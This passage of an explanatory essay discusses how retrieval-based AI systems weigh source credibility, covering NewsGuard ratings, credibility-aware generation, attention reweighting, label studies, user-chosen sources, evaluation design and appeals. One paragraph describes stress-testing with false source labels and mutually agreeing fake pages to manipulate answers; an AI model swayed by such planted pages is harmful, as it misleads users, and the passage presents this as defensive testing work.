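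Missing samples aren't evidence of benzene either. The system would help the resident most by reporting that nobody has published a test from the burnt district, that the utility's notice relies on samples from elsewhere, and that a hydrologist advises against drinking the water. The system can use the probability to decide how much to search and how firmly to write.

### Excluding and reranking

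The chatbot NewsGuard AI is a working example of exclusion. NewsGuard (2026) launched it in June and limits it to about 12,000 sources that its journalists rate as reliable, a third of the 36,000 it has rated. These include single-author sites and Substacks, so the rule does not penalise a writer for using a platform. But it excludes every writer whom NewsGuard has not rated, which would probably include the hydrologist. The chatbot also checks claims against a catalogue of 64,000 false ones, so it combines publisher ratings with a check on claims. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* that NewsGuard extended it to France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the UK in September.

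Excluding authors who score below a cut-off works badly with partial pooling if the cut-off is above the average at which newcomers start. A system that required a score of 0.75 would exclude every newcomer on the platform with the 0.70 average, and they could raise their scores only if the system checked posts that it didn't use.

Reranking can cause a milder version of this problem. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested a rule that updated their source weights after each of ten queries, using the correct relevance labels as feedback. The weight for government pages rose from 0.90 to 0.995. Blogs never reached the top five, so the rule received no feedback on them and their weight stayed at 0.50. A developer can prevent this by regularly checking a random sample of low-ranked pages.

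### Telling the model

Pan and colleagues use the term "credibility-aware generation" for the labelling method described earlier. They trained models to use the labels by fine-tuning them on about 15,000 examples. Each example contained a question, labelled documents and an explanation of how the labels and the text led to the correct answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations after being given the answers.

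The researchers then tested the models on news questions where three-quarters of the documents were fabricated. These are the scores for models built on LLaMA-2-7B, where 1 is perfect:

| Model and input | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model, no labels | 0.179 |
| Original model, with labels | 0.213 |
| Model trained on the same questions without labels, then given labels | 0.383 |
| Model trained to use labels, with labels | 0.442 |

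Most of the improvement came from general training on question answering. Learning to use the labels added about 0.06. It added more on other tests, including 0.24 on questions with outdated documents, but the labels there reflected relevance and age, not the source's reliability.

Giving credibility labels to a model that hasn't been trained to use them is risky. The labels raised ChatGPT's score on the news questions from 0.231 to 0.408 but lowered LLaMA-2-70B's from 0.430 to 0.279. These models date from 2023, and current ones may well follow labels better. The labels were also all correct, because the researchers knew which stories were fake.

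Pan and colleagues argue that labelling doubtful documents is better than discarding them, because credibility estimates can be wrong and a discarded document may contain the answer. Their trained model beat models that received only the better documents, but those models lacked its training, so the comparison doesn't show how much keeping the doubtful documents helped.

A developer who can change a model's internals can adjust its attention instead. *CrAM* (2024) does this using the probability that each document contains no misinformation, which is close to what partial pooling estimates. *CrEst* compares this approach with putting scores in the prompt. On the general-knowledge questions where prompting helped a small Mistral model, adjusting attention helped less, raising accuracy from 59.7% to 61.4%. Where prompting made a Gemma model less accurate, adjusting attention raised its accuracy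 from 26.6% to 36.8%. A developer therefore has to test both methods on the model they plan to use.

### Showing ratings to users

NewsGuard's paid browser extension puts a score beside each rated source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites, a feature NewsGuard (2026) announced on May 12, 2026. OpenAI and Google have not built the ratings into their products. If an answer cites the Russian state agency TASS, for example, the user sees a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". The Chrome Web Store lists 20,000 users for the extension, a tiny fraction of the people who use these chatbots.

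The extension does not change which pages the chatbot retrieves or what it writes. A user who sees a low score must still work out which sentences depend on that source and whether they are wrong.

The best evidence on whether such labels change behaviour comes from Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. In May and June 2020 they paid a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard's extension, which put coloured shields beside links in search results and social media. They surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing data for 968.

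After about three weeks, the labels had no detectable effect on how much unreliable news people read. They also didn't reduce belief in popular false stories about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, and the study was large enough to rule out even small average effects on belief. One reason is that most people had little to change, since more than 65% had not visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment.

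The tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets may have benefited. The average rating of the news they read rose by 5.4% while they had the labels and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free version ended. Aslett and colleagues suggest that these participants had learned which sites to avoid. However, the group was small and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs another test.

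The experiment measured which sites people visited, but chatbot users often read only the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews research in which showing sources made people more confident in an AI system's answers. Other studies found that people often did not check the links. A good score beside a link could therefore lead people to trust a sentence that the linked page does not support.

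Labels are also hard to interpret without an explanation. *From Tool to Teacher* (2026) points out that users are rarely told where search labels such as "Highly Cited" come from or what they mean. In the water example, a score of 92 beside the newspaper would be less useful than a note that its story repeats the utility's notice.

### Letting users choose

Users can also choose sources themselves. In 2025, Google introduced Preferred Sources, which lets people pick outlets to see more often in the Top Stories section of its search results. A similar feature in an AI system would partly solve the cold-start problem for local writers. A resident who knows the hydrologist's work could add the newsletter before any rater had heard of it.

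Choosing a source does not make it more accurate, so a user's choice of sources should affect which pages the system retrieves but not how likely it considers their claims to be true. Someone who selects only outlets that share their politics should still learn that a court record contradicts a story. If the choice also affected the system's judgment of accuracy, users would be able to decide which claims it reports as true.

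### Different questions, different mixes

On medical questions, retrieval systems should give the publisher a lot of weight, because much medical knowledge changes slowly, institutions can have specialists review it, and errors can injure people. Yao and colleagues found that keeping only the most authoritative page improved answers in a test that included medical questions. But a hospital's general advice page may lag behind a new trial, so systems should let a specialist's claim override the page if the specialist cites the trial and the trial supports the claim.

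In the first hours of breaking news, there are few independent reports, and many reports repeat one another. The system therefore has to rely more on the records of the outlet and the reporter, and on whether the reporter witnessed the event or is passing on someone else's account. It should also date its answer and search again when the user returns, because early reports can be wrong even when they are honest.

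For specialist subjects, the author's record matters most. Writers on the same platform range from leading engineers to people repeating rumours, so *k* should be small. A well-known newspaper may have no reporter who understands the subject. Finding enough checked claims is difficult, so the system may also have to use published papers, working code or predictions that others can score.

Political disputes often mix facts with judgements. A system can take a senator's vote on a bill from the official record without rating any outlet. Whether the bill was a mistake depends partly on values, so a source's track record cannot settle it, and the system should attribute views on it to the people who hold them. Publisher ratings are weak evidence in political disputes, since many of the outlets are partisan and the accuracy of their articles varies widely.

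### Testing the combination

A developer should test the combined scheme on claims that were not used to set its scores. Hwang and colleagues used 200 questions from each dataset to estimate how reliable their sources were and a separate 1,400 to test the system. A real deployment needs a stricter split, in which the test claims are newer than the records and some come from writers the system has never seen. The people who check the claims should not see who made them.

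The test should score finished answers, because a better ranking can still produce a wrong answer. It should also compare the full system with versions that each lack one level, to show whether author records, for instance, add anything to publisher ratings. To reliably detect an improvement from 76% to 80% correct, a developer needs about 1,700 questions for each version, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions. The test should also check whether the system's probabilities are accurate, so that, for example, about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are correct.

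A retrieval system can be accurate on average and still overlook accurate posts by unknown writers. To test for this, a developer could collect 100 accurate posts by people with no rating and count how many reach the model and affect its answers. Repeating the test with the same posts under well-known names would show how much the lack of a reputation lowers that count.

False source labels need a separate test. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that false health documents were harder to suppress when they were labelled as coming from more trusted types of source. A test could put a government label on a false page and an anonymous byline on a true one, then measure how often the answer changes. The test should also include groups of fake pages that agree with each other, since SearchGEO found those more persuasive than single pages.

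To test for political bias, the developer should measure what share of each side's false claims the system accepted and what share of its true claims the system rejected. Citation counts alone can't show bias. In the NewsGuard audit that Novaknown describes, chatbots cited left-leaning imitation news sites more often than right-leaning ones, but the left-leaning sites also published more.

The wording of questions should also vary. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) reports that the credibility of the sources assistants cited differed slightly depending on whether the user seemed to believe a claim or to be checking it.

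### Appeals and corrections

Authors need a way to appeal their scores, because raters make mistakes. NewsGuard dropped its "unreliable" rating of MailOnline in 2019 after the site objected, and accepted that some of its criticisms had been wrong. Appeals matter most to writers with short records. If a writer with 9 of 10 claims correct proves that the tenth was also correct, the pooled estimate rises from 0.80 to (7 + 10) / 20 = 0.85, and the writer's odds rise from 4 to 5.7. For the writer with 95 of 100 correct, one successful appeal changes the estimate by less than 0.01. Writers with short records are also the least likely to know that a score exists.

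A fair process would show writers the list of checked claims and the evidence against each one, and would have someone other than the original checker review any objection. The water question needs an answer before that review ends. In the meantime, the system could leave the disputed claim out of the calculation and tell users about the dispute if the claim affects the answer.

Corrections by writers need a different rule. If a corrected error counts as much as an uncorrected one, a writer has no incentive to admit a mistake that a checker might miss. One solution is to count a prompt correction as half an error, which would give the writer with 9 of 10 an estimate of (7 + 9.5) / 20 = 0.825. The discount should be limited, or a careless writer could routinely publish rumours and correct them the same day.

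The system also has to correct its own answers. If the utility withdraws its notice, deleting the page from the index does not help the resident who asked about the water that morning. A system that records which documents supported each answer can find the answers that relied on the notice and warn the people who received them. It can also lower the weight of the newspaper's story, which may stay online unchanged after the withdrawal.
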